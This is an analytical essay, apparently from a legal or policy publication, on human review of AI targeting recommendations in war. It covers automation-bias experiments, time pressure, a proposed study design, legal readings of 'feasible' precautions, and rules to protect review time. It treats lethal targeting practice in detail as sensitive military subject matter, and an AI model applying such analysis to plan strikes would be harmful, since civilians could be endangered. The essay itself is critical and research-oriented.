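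Another commenter asked whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them, and contrasted their caution with the 20-second checks reported from Gaza. Both accounts could be accurate, because B.'s procedure didn't require a longer check, and following a procedure isn't a cognitive bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction: if staff follow army procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. Research on how individuals think can't rule out this kind of failure.

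### Whether explanations improve review

*Black Box Warfare* also tested the effect of having the system give more of its reasons. According to the first commenter, each strike scenario in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the officer and the software. The abstract makes a weaker claim, that explanations reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. If explanations appeared only in the second experiment, differences between the two groups of participants could also account for some of the change.

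More approval is not the same as better review. Suppose that 80 of 100 suggested targets are sound and 20 are unsound, and that without explanations reviewers approve 60 of the sound ones and 10 of the unsound ones. Explanations then raise the total number of approvals from 70 to 80. There are many ways this could happen, including these two:

| Targets approved | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
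| Without explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| With explanations that help people judge | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| With explanations that only reassure them | 64 | 16 | 80 |

An experiment that recorded only approvals would give the same result in both cases, although reviewers approve four times as many unsound targets in the second. Researchers have to include suggestions they know are wrong, and count how many of these the reviewers catch, to tell the two cases apart.

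Research outside the armed forces suggests that the type of explanation affects how people review AI suggestions. Kahn and colleagues cite work showing that the most effective designs make people think critically about a suggestion and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Explanations also depend on what information the software has kept. It could give only true reasons for attacking the workshop and still leave out the carpenter's invoices. A more persuasive explanation could therefore make Talbert's triage trap worse. If the explanation linked to the raw sources, including some that weigh against the attack, the reviewer could check it.

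### West Point cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults using a task with right and wrong answers. There were 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

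After each answer, most respondents received advice and could change their minds. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was either correct or wrong. These options made eight conditions, and respondents in a ninth got no advice.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those with some background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an army's staff more trusting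 without making them better at spotting errors.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course mark. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The results on wrong and correct advice come only from the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide.

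| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of easier rounds in which it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

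The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was human made no significant difference. It did make a difference to the Israeli participants, perhaps because they were deciding whether to approve a strike, while the cadets were only identifying an aircraft.

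Kahn and colleagues call the last row of the table algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Their counts don't support this. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519 rounds in total. The analysis covers 516, so it must include nearly all of these rounds, even those in which the software agreed with the cadet. The advice was correct in about half, or 258, and they count 229 rejections of it. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to get almost nine in ten of these aircraft wrong at first, after getting 77 per cent right when practising. It is much more likely that most of them gave the right answer, learned that the software agreed, and kept it.

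The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem, and it is encouraging for armed forces. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain it, but say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, after AI tools had become much more common. Cadets are also not yet officers, let alone legal advisers in the middle of a campaign. The design tested only whether people follow a wrong suggestion, not whether they overlook a danger the software doesn't point out, as a reviewer does when missing the playground in an old photograph.

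### When people cannot look again

People deferred to a machine far more in an experiment that gave them no way to check it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight pictures in a row, each for less than a second. Half the pictures carried an enemy symbol and half carried a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

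When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people). Their accuracy fell after the robot disagreed, from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that children might die. Participants who changed their answers had been less sure of them at first than those who kept theirs.

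The participants were civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real drone operations. But it does resemble the position of an analyst who receives only a score for a suspected militant. Neither the participants nor the analyst can go back to the evidence, so the machine's output strongly influences their judgment.

Trainee officers who could see the evidence for themselves behaved very differently. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy were asked to protect a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached carrying something such as a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels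 imitating those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly, and neither correct nor wrong labels had a noticeable effect. In one set of clips, the trainees were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, so they had room to improve. The result casts some doubt on the claim that better information leads to better decisions, since people also have to use the information. With only 81 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

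Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have discounted the labels because they knew from the instructions that some could be wrong. A warning can't be the whole explanation, since people deferred to the robot despite its warning. It probably mattered more that the trainees could look for themselves. If so, requiring analysts to open the sources behind a suggestion does more to protect their judgement than reminding them that software is fallible, though it also uses up some of the time the software saves.

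### Less time and more cases

Several civilian experiments have varied how much time people get. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial-recognition system, and could then change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

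People relied on the system most when they had only two seconds. That was sensible, because the system was better at the task than they were, and it improved their accuracy most in those rounds. Even with its help, they did worse on average than the system would have done alone, and their accuracy fell when it was wrong. They were supposed to correct its errors but mostly struggled to do so, though the evidence for this is thin because the system made only two errors at each time limit. An earlier version of the experiment found a similar pattern that was not statistically significant, perhaps because the task was too easy.

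In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, an experiment on baggage X-rays, participants gave correct answers in 90.4 per cent of cases under low time pressure and 83.7 per cent under high pressure. Most of the decline came from missed prohibited items, while false alarms rose much less. A target reviewer likewise searches for something that shouldn't be there, such as a child's bicycle outside the workshop. Participants also did slightly worse with an automated aid than without one.

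*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a medical experiment on assessing tissue samples, offers a weaker hint in the same direction. Average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the AI.

These results support the premise that more time helps, at least when people would otherwise have only seconds. They don't show whether a lawyer who gets two hours for a folder instead of 20 minutes will find more errors.

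Many of these experiments may also understate automation bias in military work. Holbrook, Hua, Horowitz, Kahn and their colleagues all asked people for their own answer before showing them the machine's, whereas an analyst who uses a system like Gospel sees the suggestion first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they gave their own answer before seeing its advice, although this order also slowed them down. That supports Talbert's proposal that analysts record a first judgement before they see the software's confidence score, but the delay might lead a hurried staff to drop the practice.

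The machine's accuracy may also affect how well people review its advice. In the experiments with aircraft and with the robot, the advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make fewer unsound suggestions but also make people less likely to catch them.

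The military experiments did not test the effect of caseload, even though the argument about saved time depends on it. The cadets identified ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video. Neither group had a hundred more cases to clear before the end of a shift, or a superior demanding more targets. Hua and colleagues note that people get worse at comparing faces the longer they work at it, and an intelligence officer may do similar work for months.

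The experiments also put no civilians at risk. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or might wear them down. The Israeli participants' reluctance to follow software is some evidence of how people judge a single case, but a reviewer may no longer hesitate by the eightieth suggestion of the day.

### An experiment that would test the claim

To find out whether decision-support systems lead to closer review, researchers would have to vary the software and the workload separately. They could recruit targeting analysts and military lawyers and assign them at random to four groups:

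| | 10 targets per shift | 40 targets per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | The old way of working | The old method in a hurry |
| With software | Saved time goes to review | Saved time goes to more targets |

Supporters would expect the software to help people catch more errors when everyone reviews 10 targets. Critics would expect most of that benefit to disappear when people with the software review 40. The experiment also needs a group that reviews 40 targets without software, because a commander may demand 40 strikes whatever tools the staff has, and software might then be better than nothing. Comparing Gaza in 2014 with Gaza in 2023 can't separate the effects of software and workload, because both changed, and so did the rules.

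The researchers would plant errors that a careful person could find in the available sources. One folder might contain a photograph taken before the playground next door was built. In another, the suspect might have given his phone to his brother. A third might seem sound until the reviewer finds an invoice that the software ranked too low to display. Because these are errors of fact, the researchers would know the right answer, which they wouldn't for a close question of proportionality. Most folders would be sound, and rejecting a sound one would count as an error, so reviewers couldn't do well by rejecting everything.

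A computer log could record how long people spent on each folder and which sources they opened. The main result would be the share of planted errors they caught. If people with the software and 10 targets spent longer on each folder but caught no more errors than before, the time saved would have allowed longer review without improving judgement. If they caught more errors in less time, better information would have made up for the shorter review.

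Such a study would be feasible but would take a lot of reviewers' time. To distinguish reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors from reviewers who catch 70 per cent, researchers would normally need about 290 planted errors in each group. If every tenth folder contained an error, 30 people each reviewing 10 targets a shift would together see 300 errors in ten shifts. Researchers would need somewhat more than that, because one careless reviewer can miss many errors. Four groups of 30 would require 120 people, far fewer than took part in *Black Box Warfare*, but each person would be needed for two working weeks.

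Half of each group could also work under a superior who announces every evening how many targets the team has cleared. This would test whether a quota shortens reviews even when reviewers have time for longer ones, as B.'s account suggests it might. An army could run the whole experiment during an exercise such as the XVIII Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon.

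## Whether the law requires saved time to be spent on review

Reviewers may well catch more errors when they have more time, but a commander who wants more strikes has little reason to give them that time unless the law requires it. The treaty sets no minimum review time per target. Any legal obligation to spend saved time on review must therefore come from the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and lawyers disagree about whether faster software makes that duty stricter.

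### Two readings of "feasible"

Better software most clearly raises the legal standard, at least for armies that own it, when it makes practical a check that people could hardly make by hand. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force uses a Palantir application called Targeting Workbench, whose AI tools can search reports and other unsorted data for signs of civilians. The volume of data and the speed of targeting make such a search extremely difficult without software. If it would have taken a week, nobody could fairly blame a staff for skipping it before bombing the rocket workshop. But if it takes two minutes with the tool, the search is practically possible, and a staff that has the tool ought to use it.

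The question is harder when a check takes time that the army would rather spend on other targets. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June, accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints, but calls it "not infinitely elastic". It argues that an attacker may not create time pressure and then use it as an excuse, so an army that chooses an AI-supported way of fighting that leaves less time for verification is not excused from the precautions it skipped.

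Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, had reached a similar view by combining the duty to verify with the duty of constant care, which obliges armies to try to spare civilians throughout their operations and not only at the moment of attack. How a headquarters organises its work is therefore relevant, and they doubt that one which aims to generate as many targets as possible can comply. Their clearest example comes from a source who told +972 Magazine that Israeli units sometimes shelled the wide area in which a phone signal placed a target, often to save time, when they could have taken the precaution of locating the target more accurately with a little more work. Bo and Dorsey conclude only that it is "very difficult to see" how the personnel involved were complying with the law.

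An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, suggests that generating target recommendations rapidly can itself fall short of the duty. That seems to go too far, since a recommendation harms nobody until people act on it.

Human Rights Watch's argument is attractive but has little legal support. The briefing cites no treaty article or court ruling to connect self-imposed pressure to a breach of the law. It refers readers to *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the longer article by Dorsey and Bo. It's also hard to say which pressure is self-imposed. The United States chose the day it attacked Iran, whereas an army hunting launchers that are firing at its cities did not choose to hurry. Most campaigns fall between these two cases.

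On the other side, Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, restates the usual rule that commanders must decide in good faith on the information available at the time, even under uncertainty and time pressure. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that this leaves commanders to weigh a precaution's benefit to civilians against its military disadvantages, such as delay, danger to troops or a target's escape. The precaution is feasible if the benefit is greater. Wolf explicitly counts processing fewer targets as a disadvantage, since the same number of operators can process fewer proposals if they get more time for each. An attacker may therefore decline a check that would save civilian lives, provided the attack still meets the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality.

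This reading has the odd consequence that the law would require less checking as the tools improved. In the worked example of a staff with 100 hours a week, each target took ten staff-hours before the software arrived, so an extra hour of review meant giving up a tenth of a target. With the software, a target takes three hours, and the same extra hour means giving up a third of a target. If every strike forgone counts in full, that larger loss weighs more heavily against the extra review.

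Wolf's test depends on how much the forgone targets are worth. A staff that can handle 33 targets a week will start to include minor ones it would once have ignored, such as a shed with two rifles in it. Forgoing a third of such a target to allow a longer review is probably a smaller loss than forgoing a tenth of a missile depot. So even on the permissive reading, the law can require longer reviews once the additional targets are minor.

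The benefit of a check also depends on how often the software is wrong. Wolf considers a measure that would halve the rate of false positives, meaning civilians or civilian objects that the system marks as targets. If 20 in 100 suggestions are wrong, the measure prevents ten mistakes in every 100 suggestions. If one in 100 is wrong, it prevents one mistake in every 200, for the same effort. Wolf therefore treats finding out the error rate as the first precaution. An army that doesn't know the rate therefore has a weak basis for arguing that a further check isn't worth the effort.

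### A month-old folder and a one-minute approval

Suppose analysts and a lawyer spent ten hours verifying the rocket workshop a month ago, and the commander approves the strike today in one minute. The length of the approval doesn't by itself show whether the review was adequate. If an analyst compared this morning's images with the folder, confirmed that lorries still bring rocket parts, and told the commander so, one minute is enough to take that in, and the brief check is sound because the earlier work was. But if nobody has looked at the workshop since, the folder shows only what the building was a month ago, while its legal status depends on what it is now. The commander could study the folder for an hour and still not know whether the enemy had moved out.

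The two readings give different answers when nobody has checked whether the workshop has changed, and a check would take an analyst an hour that the staff can't spare because it is working through 50 targets today. Under Human Rights Watch's argument, the army must either make the check or leave the workshop for tomorrow, because it chose to attack 50 targets. Under Wolf's, the commander considers how likely the workshop is to have changed, how many people are at risk if it has, and what the army would lose by waiting a day.

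The two readings often give the same answer. Under either one, the commander should wait if there is a block of flats across the street and no rockets are about to leave, and may act at once if the drone shows crews fuelling rockets in the yard. The readings differ on targets of middling value with a modest chance of change, in a campaign whose momentum the commander wants to keep. The permissive reading allows a good deal in these cases, and nobody outside the headquarters can easily tell whether the commander did the weighing honestly. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that when a system produces very long lists quickly, staff may skip verification altogether, in which case the weighing doesn't happen.

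The school in Minab is close to this example, except that its entry was years old. If CNN's sources are right that the targeting platform warned commanders to have the data checked again, the warning was part of the information available to them. Iran also had not forced the timing on them. The strike is hard to defend on either reading of "feasible", which suggests that the dispute over the word matters more in the thousands of ordinary cases than in the worst ones.

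### What people and software can each verify

Wolf divides verification into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location, and argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, because sloppy work at one can undo careful work at another. In one example, a staff studies a factory thoroughly and correctly concludes that it is a lawful target. To protect the pilots, the staff then orders the attack from high altitude, and the crews bomb civilian factories that look similar.

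Legal qualification means deciding which people or objects the law allows an army to attack, either one by one or as a class, such as the active members of an armed group. Wolf found few signs that states want software to do this and none that Lavender did it. The Pentagon's AI agents that answer questions about the law of armed conflict come closer. A lawyer can decide this once for a whole class, so the decision may deserve days of work even in a hurried campaign. If an army wrongly counts civil defence workers as fighters, checking individuals won't reveal the mistake, because each of them fits the army's definition of a fighter.

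Classification means deciding whether a particular person or object belongs to the class. Sometimes the system can detect what makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it relies on substitutes, which Wolf calls proxy features. A uniform is a good proxy, while frequent changes of phone or address, which Lavender reportedly used, are weak ones that are more informative in combination. In Wolf's hypothetical example with ten such features, someone who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter, and someone who shows nine has a probability of perhaps 80 per cent.

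In another of Wolf's invented cases, the army marks only people who match the profile completely. One in 100 of the people it marks is a civilian, and it misses half of the fighters. If it also marks people who show nine-tenths of the features, it finds more fighters but marks more civilians. People have to choose the cut-off, which software can then apply consistently.

A human reviewer can then catch errors in two ways. The first is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at some of the data and judges whether the result seems right. Wolf thinks it unlikely that anyone could retrace the system's whole calculation in the time a military operation allows. The second is to check something the software has not used. The 20-second check for a man's voice did this, but the officer learned nothing from it about whether the man was a fighter.

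When the army has put a person on a list without knowing where he is, identifying and locating him come last. Someone must establish that the man in a particular house is the man on the list. Software can match a face or follow a phone, but his brother may now have the phone. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade resulted from a mistake at this stage.

The last column of this table is a rough estimate that goes beyond Wolf's article.

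| Stage | What software can supply | What people have to check | How soon the result goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Little so far | Whether the law permits attacks on this class | Usually slowly |
| Classification | Consistent scores, a measured error rate, alerts about new data | Whether the case looks right, and evidence the software did not use | Days to months for a building |
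| Identification and location | Matches of faces or phones, alerts when a target moves | Whether it is the right person or building | Minutes to hours for a person |

A month-old target folder can therefore support an attack on a bunker far better than an attack on a man, and the stage at which someone spends time on review may matter more than the amount of time spent.

Wolf's main conclusion complicates the case for longer reviews, because many precautions involve no reviewer. An army can raise the cut-off, choose better features or test the system more thoroughly before using it. These steps reduce mistakes without lengthening any review, though they may delay the system's introduction or let more fighters escape. An army must do what is feasible to avoid attacking civilians, and it might meet that duty by spending the saved time on testing. So the law can require an army to give up some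 speed, but it does not specifically require it to spend the saved time on review.

### Software that changes after the lawyer has seen it

An error rate is useful only while the system stays the same. *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (Klonowska, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, draws on 16 interviews, mostly with American and Dutch military practitioners, including the head and deputy head of the law department at West Point. Klonowska found that bringing AI into military work is slow and difficult, contrary to the usual promise, and that developers have to keep retraining and adjusting the models, sometimes at the front. She argues that this process, which she calls tinkering, makes the systems' risks seem normal and shifts what commanders consider reasonable.

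A legal adviser who was satisfied with a system's tests in March may be relying on a different model in April. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska said that armies usually cannot test updated systems adequately, and that a small change in the code can have large consequences. She also said that people who operate at high speed have no time in practice for additional precautions. If both points are right, some of the saved time should go to checking the software, and lawyers might start their review of a target folder by asking what the engineers have changed recently.

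Many systems attach a confidence score to each result, estimating how likely it is to be right. According to Klonowska, armed forces struggle to interpret these scores, which often frustrate users, and have experimented with setting thresholds in advance so that users reject the system less often. Such a threshold can make review look easier than it is, because if the screen shows only that the workshop has passed, neither the analyst nor the lawyer can see by how much. She also warns that a score does not measure legal doubt. A system trained on pictures taken in sunshine may still report 90 per cent confidence when analysing pictures taken in rain.

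Developers thus make some of the choices that determine what a commander will later regard as reasonable. Klonowska proposes a standard of "reasonable reliance", under which commanders must actively question whether to trust a system in the situation at hand. She also sees some benefits. Software that traces the indirect consequences of an attack, for instance, can broaden what a commander weighs in judging proportionality. That would improve the review and probably lengthen it.

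She interviewed 16 people between January 2022 and August 2024, before the war against Iran. That is too few people to show how common these practices are, but the interviews are still valuable because most legal writing about such systems relies on press reports about a single army.

### Rules that would keep the saving for review

Because the general duty leaves so much to the commander, narrower rules might protect review time better. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini offer a justification for such rules in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. "Meaningful human control" is the idea, from the debate on autonomous weapons, that people must have real influence over the use of force, not just a formal role. They extend it to decision-support systems, where people keep formal authority but time pressure, limited attention and opaque software can leave them with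 little influence.

The most direct rule is a cap on targets per reviewer. If no reviewer may handle more than 12 targets in a 12-hour shift, there is an hour to review each target. At the American rate of about 460 targets a day in Iran, this would have taken 39 reviewers a day, which a large military could supply. A cap would be much harder to apply to the commanders who approve strikes. If each could approve at most 20 a day, the campaign would have needed 23 of them, and the military would probably have passed the decision down to lower ranks.

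Staff could also get around a cap by listing a street of 40 houses as one target, or by calling planned strikes urgent if urgent ones are exempt. But an exemption is hard to avoid, because an army that finds 60 loaded launchers in a morning can't leave 20 of them alone once its reviewers have reached their quota. A cap also doesn't make reviewers spend the available time on review, as the Israeli officer B.'s 20-second checks showed.

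Another approach is to let the number of strikes grow only as fast as the number of reviewers. In the worked example, an army that went from 10 targets a week to 33 would need more than three times as many lawyers. Once the lawyers are in post, this rule doesn't delay strikes, so it is the easiest one for a force under attack to accept. But military lawyers take years to train, and an army may not have enough of them if war begins suddenly. Reservists help, as they did in Israel. An army could still satisfy the rule on paper by counting lawyers who spend their days on detainees and evacuations, or by filling posts with people who have had a week's training. The rule would therefore have to count the hours spent on targets instead of the number of posts.

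A rule requiring a second source tests the evidence directly. Suppose ten of every 100 suggestions are wrong. If a second, independent source exposes nine of them, one mistake remains. If the second source shares the fault of the first, all ten may get through. For example, a phone's location and a score computed from the same phone's calls are not independent, because both fail when the owner gives the phone to his son. A drone picture of the face of the person carrying the phone would reveal the change. The rule therefore has to define independence, or staff will meet it with two versions of the same information.

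A second source can be hard to get in war, because drones are scarce and a launcher may be gone before one arrives. Commanders may also relax such a rule under pressure, as when Israel reportedly halved its own requirement for Lavender's suggestions at the start of the war. A rule with a narrow exception for imminent attacks might last longer than one that commanders can relax for a whole campaign.

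Keeping records takes the least time. The system could log when a reviewer opened a folder, which sources they read, what they decided and why they rejected a proposal. Because the logging is automatic, it would take almost no time from a force under attack. Reviewers could cheat by leaving a folder open without reading it, or by rejecting a few obviously bad proposals to improve their figures, so inspectors would also need to test them with planted errors. Without a record of rejections, an army can't know how many errors its reviewers catch, though commanders may object that the logs could reach the enemy or a prosecutor. Dorsey argues that precaution includes learning from past operations, and that commanders who habitually follow a system may lose the skill to do so. The logs would show whether that was happening, if someone independent read them.

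Shereshevsky, building on work with Shany about restraint in war, proposes applying the proportionality rule more strictly to strikes that rely on such software. For example, an attack on the workshop that is expected to cause ten casualties might be lawful today, but under a stricter test the army might have to strike by day, when it expects four. This would restore some of the restraint that came from a shortage of targets, but it would be hard to enforce. An analyst could take a suggestion from Gospel, find the same workshop by hand and record it as a human discovery. Staff could also exaggerate the military advantage or understate the expected damage.

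The rule would also create awkward incentives. An army that used software to check who was in the flats would face a stricter limit than one that bombed without checking, unless the rule distinguished between software that finds targets and software that checks them. A defender whose enemy places launchers among houses would have to leave more of those launchers alone. The rule would not protect the shed outside the town, because a strike expected to break one window would pass even a very strict test. Shay's ceiling on total civilian deaths would not protect it either. Only a limit on the number of strikes, or a commander's decision to forgo some of them, would spare the shed.

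### What governments have proposed or adopted

No binding treaty explicitly governed decision-support systems when Klonowska finished her thesis in early 2026. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons deal with systems that attack without further human intervention. Bo and Dorsey advised in 2024 against widening those talks, which they thought might stall, and wanted the General Assembly's disarmament committee to take up the subject. The General Assembly passed resolutions on military AI in December 2024 and December 2025, and the second led to the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

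Governments have also issued political statements: a 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI, a 2025 Paris declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, and the documents of several summits. Human Rights Watch complains that these initiatives stick to abstract language about "responsibility" and may obscure duties that states already have. The ICRC's advice to preserve tactical patience is closer to a rule about review time, but it contains no figures and is not binding.

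Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots go much further, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states ensure, among other things, that systems are traceable and that their speed and scale stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". That condition could become a cap on caseload if someone put a number on it. But the moratorium would force an army under attack back to slower methods while its enemy kept the faster ones. The words "as the basis" also leave a gap, since Israel already says that a person's presence in Lavender cannot be the only ground for attacking them.

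National rules are mostly general too. Australia adopted a Defence AI Policy in March 2026, but a writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, objects that the policy sets out principles without yet defining an operational standard. The article describes a commander with 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from a system they did not build and cannot fully audit. The Israeli requirement that an analyst independently examine each suggestion is more specific than anything in the international statements, but an army can quickly change its own procedures.

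One American proposal, from the advocacy group ARI, would set a default minimum of five seconds for people to review lethal decisions that are not urgent. Defences against incoming projectiles would be exempt, and commanders could waive the minimum when operations required it. The minimum might stop a machine from firing before anyone can object, but it would do little for the review of planned targets, since B.'s 20 seconds were already four times as long.

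Members of Congress have mostly asked for information about AI in targeting, as in the House proposal to require a report. They have dealt with staffing only indirectly. In 2026 the Senate advanced an effort to investigate the use of military lawyers as immigration judges, while Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited the use of these lawyers. The Pentagon cut most of the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, even though the law requires it to have the centre.
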